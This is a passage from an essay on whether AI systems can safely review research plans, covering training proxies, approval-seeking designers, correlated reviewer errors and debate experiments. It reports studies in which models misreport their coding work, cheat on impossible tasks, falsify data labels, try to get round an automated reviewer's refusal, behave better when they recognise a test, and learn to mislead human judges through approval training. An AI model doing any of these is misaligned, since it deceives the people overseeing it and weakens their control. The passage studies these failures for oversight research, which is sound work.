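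Greenblatt thinks that AI systems that are good enough at the start, even if imperfect, will use their position to make their successors wiser and more trustworthy, and that those successors will do the same for the next generation. He calls the range of starting points from which this works the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but much less sure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start, he estimates a better than 90% chance that the systems would manage the risks with perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. He still thinks deferring in a hurry would be very dangerous, and he would much prefer more time.

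He would also defer to systems that are only a little more capable than the job requires, and no smarter than the best human experts, because such systems are easier for people to oversee and less likely to scheme. This fits the case for using a modest, familiar model as an ethics reviewer. But that reviewer would eventually have to judge the work of designers more capable than itself, so deferring to it wouldn't remove the expertise gap.

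Greenblatt also allows for partial deference, in which people trust AI systems with some tasks and keep the others. A company could let an AI reviewer decide whether the training code for the honesty plan matches the written description, and leave people to decide whether the honesty test is good enough. People would then still have to judge the hard part, which they may not understand.

### A training proxy can be wrong in ways nobody sees

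Bowkis and colleagues accept that skills can transfer, but argue that people couldn't tell whether a particular transfer had worked. They distinguish the true task, which people want the AI to do, from the training proxy, an easier task that people can score. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests.

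The two look closely related, and a model that predicted the results well might have learned a lot about why models lie. But the quality of the tests limits how useful the proxy is. The MASK honesty test doesn't count evasive answers as lies, so a model trained to predict MASK scores would learn that very evasive models score very well. Its predictions would be right every time, and nothing in its training would identify this as a fault in the test. Someone would have to be able to recognise a better test to find out whether the model could design one.

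In all the experiments in this section, the researchers know the skill transferred because they had the answers to check against. Burns and colleagues knew which labels were correct, and Sun and colleagues had solutions to the hard problems. A board could not check its AI reviewer this way if the reviewer approved a plan that nobody on the board understood.

A reviewer's good record is evidence mainly about plans similar to those it has already judged. Suppose a reviewer makes no mistakes on 100 plans whose outcomes are known. If its true error rate were *e*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *e* is above about 3%. The board can therefore be fairly sure that the error rate is under about 3% for plans like those 100. The calculation doesn't apply to a new plan that comes from a more capable designer or uses a method that none of the 100 used.

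Some people expect that training models on more and more tasks with checkable answers will eventually give them good judgement on everything else. They point out that models already write well, although good writing has no exact definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing and have given models plenty of feedback on it. Writing is therefore a fuzzy task with reliable human feedback, and the difficult cases are fuzzy tasks where that feedback is unreliable.

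They see two ways to validate a proxy. Researchers could develop a theory of how AI systems generalise that was good enough to predict which skills would transfer. Or they could get better at judging the true task, for example by having AI systems debate it, and use that judgement to check whether the skills had transferred.

In the meantime, researchers can test models on substitutes for the true task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training models on different proxies and comparing them on research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended. Researchers could also use questions that an expert finds easy and a non-expert finds hard, with the expert's answer as the ground truth. An ethics board could apply this approach to real plans by training a reviewer using only lay members' verdicts, then comparing its decisions on technical plans with those of specialists.

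Such tests would show which proxies fail and could show how quickly performance drops as cases get harder. A slow, steady decline would be some reason to trust the reviewer a little beyond the hardest case tested. But the tests include only problems that people have been able to solve, and a new AI system may raise questions that nobody has settled.

AI agents have run into the same limit in practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced them significantly on public tests. Anthropic cautions in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that such tests are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and it didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

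### Who checks the judge's values?

To judge whether another system has good values, an AI system also needs good values itself. People could use a third system to check the judge's values, but that system would need checking too. If people could check the judge's values directly, they might have little need for an AI judge. So it can seem that nobody could safely automate this kind of judgement without first solving the problem that automation was meant to help solve.

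One reply is that the first judge only has to be good enough. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* rejects the idea that an AI system's motivations would have to be "exactly right" after reflection. That standard might suit a system with unlimited power over everyone. But an ethics reviewer with flawed values can still do useful work, as human reviewers do, if people can appeal and reverse its decisions.

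Greenblatt's basin is another possible reply, since each generation of judges might correct some of the last one's faults. Whether this works depends on whether errors shrink or grow from one generation to the next. Suppose each new judge keeps a fraction *r* of its predecessor's errors and adds new errors in a fraction *c* of cases. If *r* is below 1, the error rate settles at *c* / (1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5 and *c* = 1%, an initial error rate of 10% would fall towards 2%. If the error rate instead grew by a fifth with each generation, it would rise from 10% to about 62% after ten generations.

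Burns and colleagues tested a similar chain, in which each model taught a slightly larger one. This worked considerably better than a single large step on chess puzzles, but it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the most value-laden of the three. Training ethics reviewers in a chain might therefore help little. Burns and colleagues could also check each model against correct answers. To find out whether *r* was below 1 for judgements of value, researchers would have to count the errors, which requires an independent way of recognising them.

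A third reply is that people rarely verify one another's values before trusting them. Scientists rely on results they will never reproduce, and patients rely on doctors whose values they can't check. They can do this because other people may notice mistakes, those responsible can be held to account, and conduct is fairly predictable. An AI reviewer that behaved consistently in unusual cases and accepted correction could earn some trust in the same way. This answers the demand for proof of good values before anyone uses the system. It helps less when a mistake would stay hidden or do its damage before anyone could correct it, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about mistakes of this kind.

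The regress therefore doesn't rule out AI judges of values. People can start the chain by labelling moral cases they find clear, and they can keep the power to overrule later judgements. They still face the ordinary difficulty of knowing whether the judge is right about less clear cases.

### Good values without foresight

A reviewer's values could carry over to hard cases even if its ability to predict consequences does not. Human writing is full of moral judgements, so a large model has many examples to draw on when it is told who will be harmed and how badly. Much less has been written about what a new training method will do to a new model. A reviewer of the honesty plan might rightly insist on being at least 80% sure that the honesty test works, but then approve the plan because it put the probability at 90% when the evidence supported only 50%.

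Conversely, a model could forecast results well, because finished experiments provide many correct answers to learn from, and still give too little weight to the people who bear the risk. Hard plans can also raise moral questions that easy ones don't. A reviewer that learned its ethics from studies of consenting volunteers may have no consistent standard for how much risk a company should be allowed to impose on millions of people who never consented.

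None of the training experiments described here scores values and foresight separately on the same research plans. Burns and colleagues included ethics datasets among their 22 language tasks, but their main results report typical performance across all the tasks. Tong and colleagues trained their models to predict citations, and Gong and colleagues trained theirs to predict journal tiers. Citation counts and journal tiers reflect many considerations, and neither was meant to measure ethics.

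Researchers could separate the two by training a reviewer on easy plans and then giving it hard ones in two versions. In one version, the plan would come with an agreed account of its consequences, and the reviewer would only have to say whether they were acceptable. A varied panel of people could judge those answers without understanding the technical details. In the other version, the reviewer would get a fixed rule, such as "reject if the chance of serious harm is above 5%", and would have to estimate that chance. These plans would describe experiments that finished after the reviewer's training data ended, so researchers could compare its estimates with what happened.

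A reviewer that did well on the first version and badly on the second would need better forecasts, perhaps from a separate model or an outside expert. More moral training wouldn't help it. A reviewer with the opposite results could still supply forecasts to a human board. Even a reviewer that passed both versions might fail on a whole plan, because nobody would have told it which consequences to consider. The board in the Linux case had to notice that people would be deceived before it could ask whether deceiving them was acceptable. A third version could test this by giving the reviewer only the plan and recording whether it raised the issue that mattered.

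## What happens when designers aim for the reviewer's approval?

A reviewer could pass every test in the last section and still approve bad plans in practice, because those tests would use ordinary plans, and a designer who wants approval is unlikely to submit one. People often draft several versions and send the one they think the reviewer will like. A company can have an AI designer write hundreds of versions and then submit the one that scores highest. It can also use the reviewer's verdicts to train the designer to write plans that score well.

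Both practices favour good plans, but they also favour plans whose faults the reviewer overlooks. Reviewers usually reject plans with faults they notice, so any faults in approved plans are mostly ones they can't see.

### Picking the best of 100 plans

A simple model shows how much this matters. A plan's true quality, *Q*, is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reviewer gives the plan a score *S* = *Q* + *E*, where the error *E* is independent of *Q* and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. The designer writes 100 plans and submits the one with the highest score.

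The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. Scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *σ*²), so the winning score averages 2.51 × √(1 + *σ*²). On average, a fraction 1 / (1 + *σ*²) of that comes from quality and the rest from error, so the winning plan's expected quality is 2.51 / √(1 + *σ*²).

| Standard deviation of the error (*σ*) | Chance of picking the better of two random plans | Winning plan's expected score | Winning plan's expected quality |
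|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 1 | 75% | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 60% | 7.93 | 0.79 |

When *σ* rises from 1 to 3, the winning score more than doubles, but the winning plan's expected quality falls by more than half. A reviewer with a *σ* of 3 would pick the better of two random plans 60% of the time, roughly the same as Fable 5's score on TASTE.

Even this reviewer does better than chance, but about one time in five the winning plan would be worse than average, compared with about one time in a hundred when *σ* is 1. A company that took the score of 7.93 at face value would think the winning plan was about three times as good as the best of the 100 really is.

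Rare but large errors can do more damage. Suppose a reviewer judges plans perfectly, except that it mistakes one serious flaw for a great strength, and 1% of plans have that flaw. On randomly chosen plans, it would be right 99% of the time. But if a designer writes 100 plans, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one has the flaw, in which case a flawed plan will get the highest score. With 500 plans, the chance is over 99%.

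A reviewer of the honesty plan who didn't know about MASK's loophole for evasive answers would prefer whichever version had produced the most evasive model in a pilot study. If the company also trained the designer on the reviewer's verdicts, the designer might learn to produce plans with this flaw every time, rather than rarely.

### An experiment in training for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how training for approval affects people's ability to judge the results. It predates the project with nine AI agents. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training with a reward model.

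Wen and colleagues studied two small language models. One read long passages, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice, and the other wrote computer programs. Thirty-five paid readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges saw work from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the correct ones.

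When Wen and colleagues trained models to win people's approval, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. The share of wrong programs that judges accepted rose from 30% to 48%. For wrong answers, it rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they hadn't become careless. Training models on correctness instead made them right more often, and their wrong answers misled people much less.

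Later work casts doubt on how much of this effect would appear in a well-run training process. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the earlier study's code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. The model in training could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the main way to score higher was to sound convincing.

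Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the question-answering experiment, but they used a newer model, gave it the full passages and had it write out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains much of the difference. They didn't repeat the programming experiment, in which the software had also cut about a third of the problem descriptions, or the tests with human judges. They still agree that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial products.

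Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said popular training software often shortens texts in this way, and that they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose because real judges don't have time to check long articles.

The original experiment may fairly represent a reviewer outside its expertise, even if it is a poor guide to ordinary AI training. Like the reward model without the passage, such a reviewer can tell whether an argument sounds convincing but lacks the knowledge to tell whether it is true. In the corrected experiment, the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it, so being right was a good way to win approval. Training for approval is therefore most dangerous when the reviewer can't check the work and the designer has no easy way to do the work well.

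Other research has found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on approval raised the share of answers that got the top rating to over 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can push a model towards agreeing uncritically with its users.

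Approval can be an unreliable guide to values as well as facts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer questions about values without having a settled opinion. In two datasets of the kind developers use for training, the raters' inconsistencies leaned in one direction, so they didn't cancel out. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on what was harmful.

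### How often do models misreport their work?

A designer that aims for approval may also exaggerate what it has done. Some models from early 2026 did this often. Bowkis and colleagues cite GPT-5.5's lies about impossible coding tasks and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of such tasks.

In tests, newer models have reported on their work much more honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one test, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra.

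The system card also describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which the models labelled data for a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and Sol in 36 of 100.

Minor misreporting remains common. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, an automated monitor flagged minor problems, such as overstating confidence or success, in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of Sol's. It flagged serious problems in only 0.063% and 0.135% of runs, respectively.

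These improvements may be partly due to models recognising tests. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, so a reviewer who read it would have less evidence.

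### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

A flawed plan can pass review without any dishonesty if the designer and the reviewer make the same mistake. Suppose each overlooks 10% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of these flaws. If the reviewer misses half of the flaws that the designer missed, both will miss 5%. A reviewer built from the same model as the designer, or trained on much the same data, could easily miss many of the same flaws.

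Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a way to measure how similar two models' mistakes are. Simply counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, called CAPA, therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

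For multiple-choice questions with *k* options, and models that give the correct answer with average probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂:

chance agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1)

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. Chance agreement is then 0.64 + 0.04 / 3, or about 0.653. The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong answer. If the models actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it reflects differences in confidence.

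Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since the more similar models were often more accurate too. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Meta model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model 51%.

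They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. These results are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity caused the judges' favouritism. They also come from multiple-choice questions, and similarity might matter less when models judge long research plans.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or basic design, but accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

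Kim and colleagues also found that when an AI judge marked other models by comparing their answers with its own, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. It gave stronger models too little credit because it marked them down for correct answers that differed from its own wrong ones. An ethics reviewer that knew less than the designer could similarly approve a plan based on a mistake they shared, or block a good plan for correcting one of the reviewer's mistakes.

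More recent models still have this problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Independent reviewers and fresh checks

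An organisation can reduce these risks by averaging several reviewers' scores or by sending the chosen plan to a new reviewer. How much either helps depends on how independent the reviewers are.

In the example with 100 plans and a *σ* of 3, the winning plan had an expected quality of 0.79. Averaging the scores of ten reviewers with independent errors would raise this to 1.82, slightly higher than with one reviewer whose *σ* is 1. But if half of the variance in each reviewer's error is shared by all of them, ten reviewers would raise it only to 1.03, and no number of reviewers could raise it above 1.07.

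A fresh check uses a reviewer whose scores played no part in choosing the plan. Suppose a single reviewer chose the plan, and the new reviewer's errors are equally large but independent. The new score will then average 0.79, the plan's expected quality, instead of the first reviewer's 7.93. One fresh score is unreliable, but the average of several would show that the original score was much too high. But if the new reviewer shares half of the first one's error variance, the new score will average 4.36, and the plan will still look excellent.

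A second reviewer also stops being an independent check once designers learn from its verdicts. If a company revises a plan until the second reviewer approves it, the company is selecting for plans that benefit from that reviewer's errors as well as the first's. The company could avoid this by limiting how often each plan can go to the second reviewer and never using that reviewer's verdicts in training.

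Tests written after a model's training can reveal real differences between models. OpenAI wrote two of its tests of Astra after training had finished, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. One begins just after an automated reviewer has refused to let the model do something. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other test, the model meets a warning or a barrier while working. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

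The best fresh check on a research plan may be new evidence. Someone outside the honesty project could write new questions, put them to a small model trained according to the plan, and count evasive answers as failures. The designer couldn't have fitted the plan to those questions, and the result wouldn't depend on how persuasively the designer had described the plan.

But someone has to know to test for evasion. Ten AI reviewers that lack knowledge of the loophole will all miss it, even if ten different companies built them. In that case, one expert, or a critic with a reason to look for the flaw and explain it, would help more than another reviewer with the same gap.

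## Can a debate between experts inform a reviewer who is not one?

A critic helps a reviewer most when it knows the subject and has a reason to look for flaws. Debate can give an AI system that reason. Two AI systems that understand a question argue about it in front of a judge who doesn't, and each can win by exposing the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

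Both debaters see the question and state an answer of their own choosing, and they may agree. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best way to win, and training a system to win should make it honest. Developers could then ask the trained system for answers without holding a debate each time. An ethics board could also hold a debate about each plan and read it before voting.

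In an example from the paper, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater picks the point that matters most. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can see who wins when two champions play the game out.

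### What the mathematics proves

To study the idea formally, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, *H*, that answers yes or no. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, *q*. They asked which questions *H* could settle with help. In the formulas, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

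- With no help, the answer is *H*(*q*).
- With one debater, who supplies evidence *x*, it is ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*). A claim stands if some evidence for it would convince the judge.
- With a second debater, who replies with *y*, it is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*). Alice now needs a statement that survives every possible reply.

Each further round adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists believe this class is far larger than the one *H* could solve alone.

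Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many of the first 2³⁰ numbers (about a billion) are prime, and gives the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and after 30 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and whether that number is prime.

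The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never misjudges the final step. Irving and colleagues call such results analogies and leave the question of whether debate works with people to experiments. Their original scheme could also require the honest debater to take exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many.

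Another assumption matters more for ethics. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as defining what is correct. A proof that relies on this assumption can show that a debate will reach the verdict that follows from a reviewer's judgements, but not that those judgements are right.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program given only six pixels of each image. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%. It was only 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit at the start. A board that holds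 debates should therefore make both sides commit to a position before they begin.

### Debating the honesty plan

Suppose Alice argues for approving the honesty plan, in which a company would reward its next model for high scores on the MASK honesty test, and Bob argues against it. Alice says that a pilot model's score rose from 70% to 95%. Bob replies that the model may simply have stopped answering awkward questions. Alice says that a model would gain nothing by dodging questions, because the test rewards honesty. Bob says this is false, because the score is one minus the rate of lying and the test doesn't count evasive answers as lies.

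They now disagree about whether a model that dodged every question would get a perfect score. A reviewer who knows nothing about honesty tests can settle this by reading the scoring rule, or by asking someone to run the scoring program on ten evasive answers. If the result is 100%, Bob is right. But the reviewer relied on Bob to think of the loophole. If neither debater had known about it, the debate would probably have ended in approval.

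Alice could reply that the plan includes a separate penalty for evasive answers, and the reviewer could check that. But if Bob then argued that the penalty was too small, they would be disagreeing about how a model would behave after training that hasn't happened yet. The reviewer couldn't settle that by reading any document, and might not be able to with a quick test either.

The reviewer also has to decide how much the loophole should lower their estimate of the chance that the test works, and the debate doesn't show this. Irving and colleagues recognised that many judgements combine several pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument. They suggested that one debater summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works well when the pieces combine simply, such as by addition, but they weren't sure that it would work in general.

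### When the dispute is about values

A factual dispute can end with something both sides have to accept, such as a scoring rule or a pixel in an image. It is less clear what could end a dispute about how much risk a company may impose on people who never agreed to it. Irving and colleagues accepted that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. People may not give up a mistaken first reaction, and they tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe.

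Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell developed this point in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that debate depends on how people judge questions of both fact and value, and that bias can affect both kinds of judgement. They therefore wanted social scientists to study how people judge debates.

A reviewer can check parts of some disputes about values. Bob might show that the board refused a smaller risk of the same kind last year, or that the plan could harm a group missing from its list of affected people. Either point could change a fair-minded reviewer's verdict. But if both sides agree on who would be harmed and how badly, and still disagree about whether the benefit justifies it, further debate may only favour the better speaker.

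### Why early results looked better

In the 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues, people questioned a single AI assistant, with no opposing debater. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), by Julian Michael and colleagues, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. The judges answered questions about a passage that only the experts could read, and they were more accurate with debate. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

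Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also found that debate beat consultancy when language models did the arguing. More capable consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could usually see everything relevant. Debate helped less in these tasks, and sometimes not at all.

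When a passage is hidden from the judge, a debater can win by quoting the sentence that settles the question, and the judge doesn't need much skill to use it. If the judge already has the passage, the quotation adds little, so the debater has to help with the reasoning instead.

Comparing debate with consultancy also made debate look good, because experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant is then right only 50% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it believes. If the consultant is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it is too, which leaves debate less room to improve on the result.

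An ethics reviewer can usually read the whole plan, and their lack of expertise mainly limits what they can work out from it. Experiments in which the judge sees everything are therefore a better guide than those that hide material from the judge, although a debater could still reveal something the designer left out, such as a failed pilot study.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran such an experiment with AI judges. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model was then given the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition,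 open consultancy, was the same but had no critic.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for approving everything. They calculated a score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones, then averaged the two:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge approves all 100. Its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 140/170, or 0.82, for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

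The table shows how much debate changed each judge's macro-F1. The last two columns give the share of each judge's correct verdicts in which it had worked through the problem itself. For the programming tasks, these shares are based on samples of transcripts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
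| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

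Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that both held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. The gpt-oss judge often stopped checking when it had a critic, and summarised the critic's objection as evidence instead. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment can't show how much each one matters.

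The critic was useful even though it was the same model as the proposer and might have missed the same mistakes, because every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them. But the successful judges ended up within three points of the critic's score. An ethics reviewer with a good critic might therefore do about as well as the critic, and would still miss most of the flaws the critic missed.

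Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. In the debate about the honesty plan, Bob's explanation of the scoring rule would probably provide most of the benefit, and a board could ask for a single written critique instead of a long exchange. The experiment measured only the judges' verdicts, so longer debates might still be useful for training the debaters.

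Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and a simpler prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3. Programs and puzzles also have definite right answers. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could reveal a hidden confounder in an experiment or an unstated assumption in a research proposal, but they leave this for future work.

### What happens when people judge

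Two studies of human judges were less encouraging. Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could improve on an AI system that they knew was right most of the time. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an OpenAI model whose answers were right three times out of four. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a debate with one turn each.

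People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but accepting its answers would have made them right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance. A reviewer adds nothing by agreeing with a designer who is right, so the cases where the model was wrong matter most here.

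In the second experiment, 106 people each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. People with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Another ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe. The lists' weak advice may also have contributed, since experts thought only about 40% of their points would help a non-expert.

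Recchia and colleagues also found a sign that people in the 2022 trial relied on what they already knew and otherwise deferred to the assistant. Those who got the factual questions right exchanged fewer messages with it than those who got them wrong, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the reading questions, so people's own knowledge probably explains only part of the gain.

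An ethics reviewer always knows which answer the designer wants, and may also assume that a capable designer must be right. A debate that begins after the reviewer has formed that impression may come too late to change it. A board could reduce this risk by having members read the critique before the designer's defence, though that might bias them against the plan instead.

The order of the speakers and their style may both affect the verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to each judge one of 68 AI debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, the researchers kept the story's evidence the same but had one side use a manipulative style: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies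 or repeated appeals to an early impression.

On average, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Each style seemed to help, but too few readers saw each one to be sure about any single style. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a manipulative style, and they were less likely than the others to choose that side (48% compared with 63%).

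People named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. If about half read each kind of debate, they were right about 52% of the time overall, hardly better than guessing. But Liu and colleagues used only four stories and never swapped the order within a story, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves. They also chose tempting innocent suspects and kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary debates might mislead people less.

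Participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Better judges may have paid more attention to evidence, so telling everyone to focus on it might not improve accuracy by as much. It would still be a sensible instruction for an ethics board, and following it would resemble the checking that the successful AI judges did. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to scientific arguments.

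### Flaws that neither side can find

Even a careful judge can't settle a debate if the honest debater can't find the flaw. Suppose Alice defends the honesty plan with an argument of 200 technical steps. Bob is confident that the conclusion is false, because similar plans have produced evasive models, but every step looks plausible and he can't tell which is wrong. If only one step is faulty and he challenges a step at random, he has one chance in 200 of picking it. An argument like Alice's is called an obfuscated argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes described experiments with human debaters in which this problem arose without anyone planning it.

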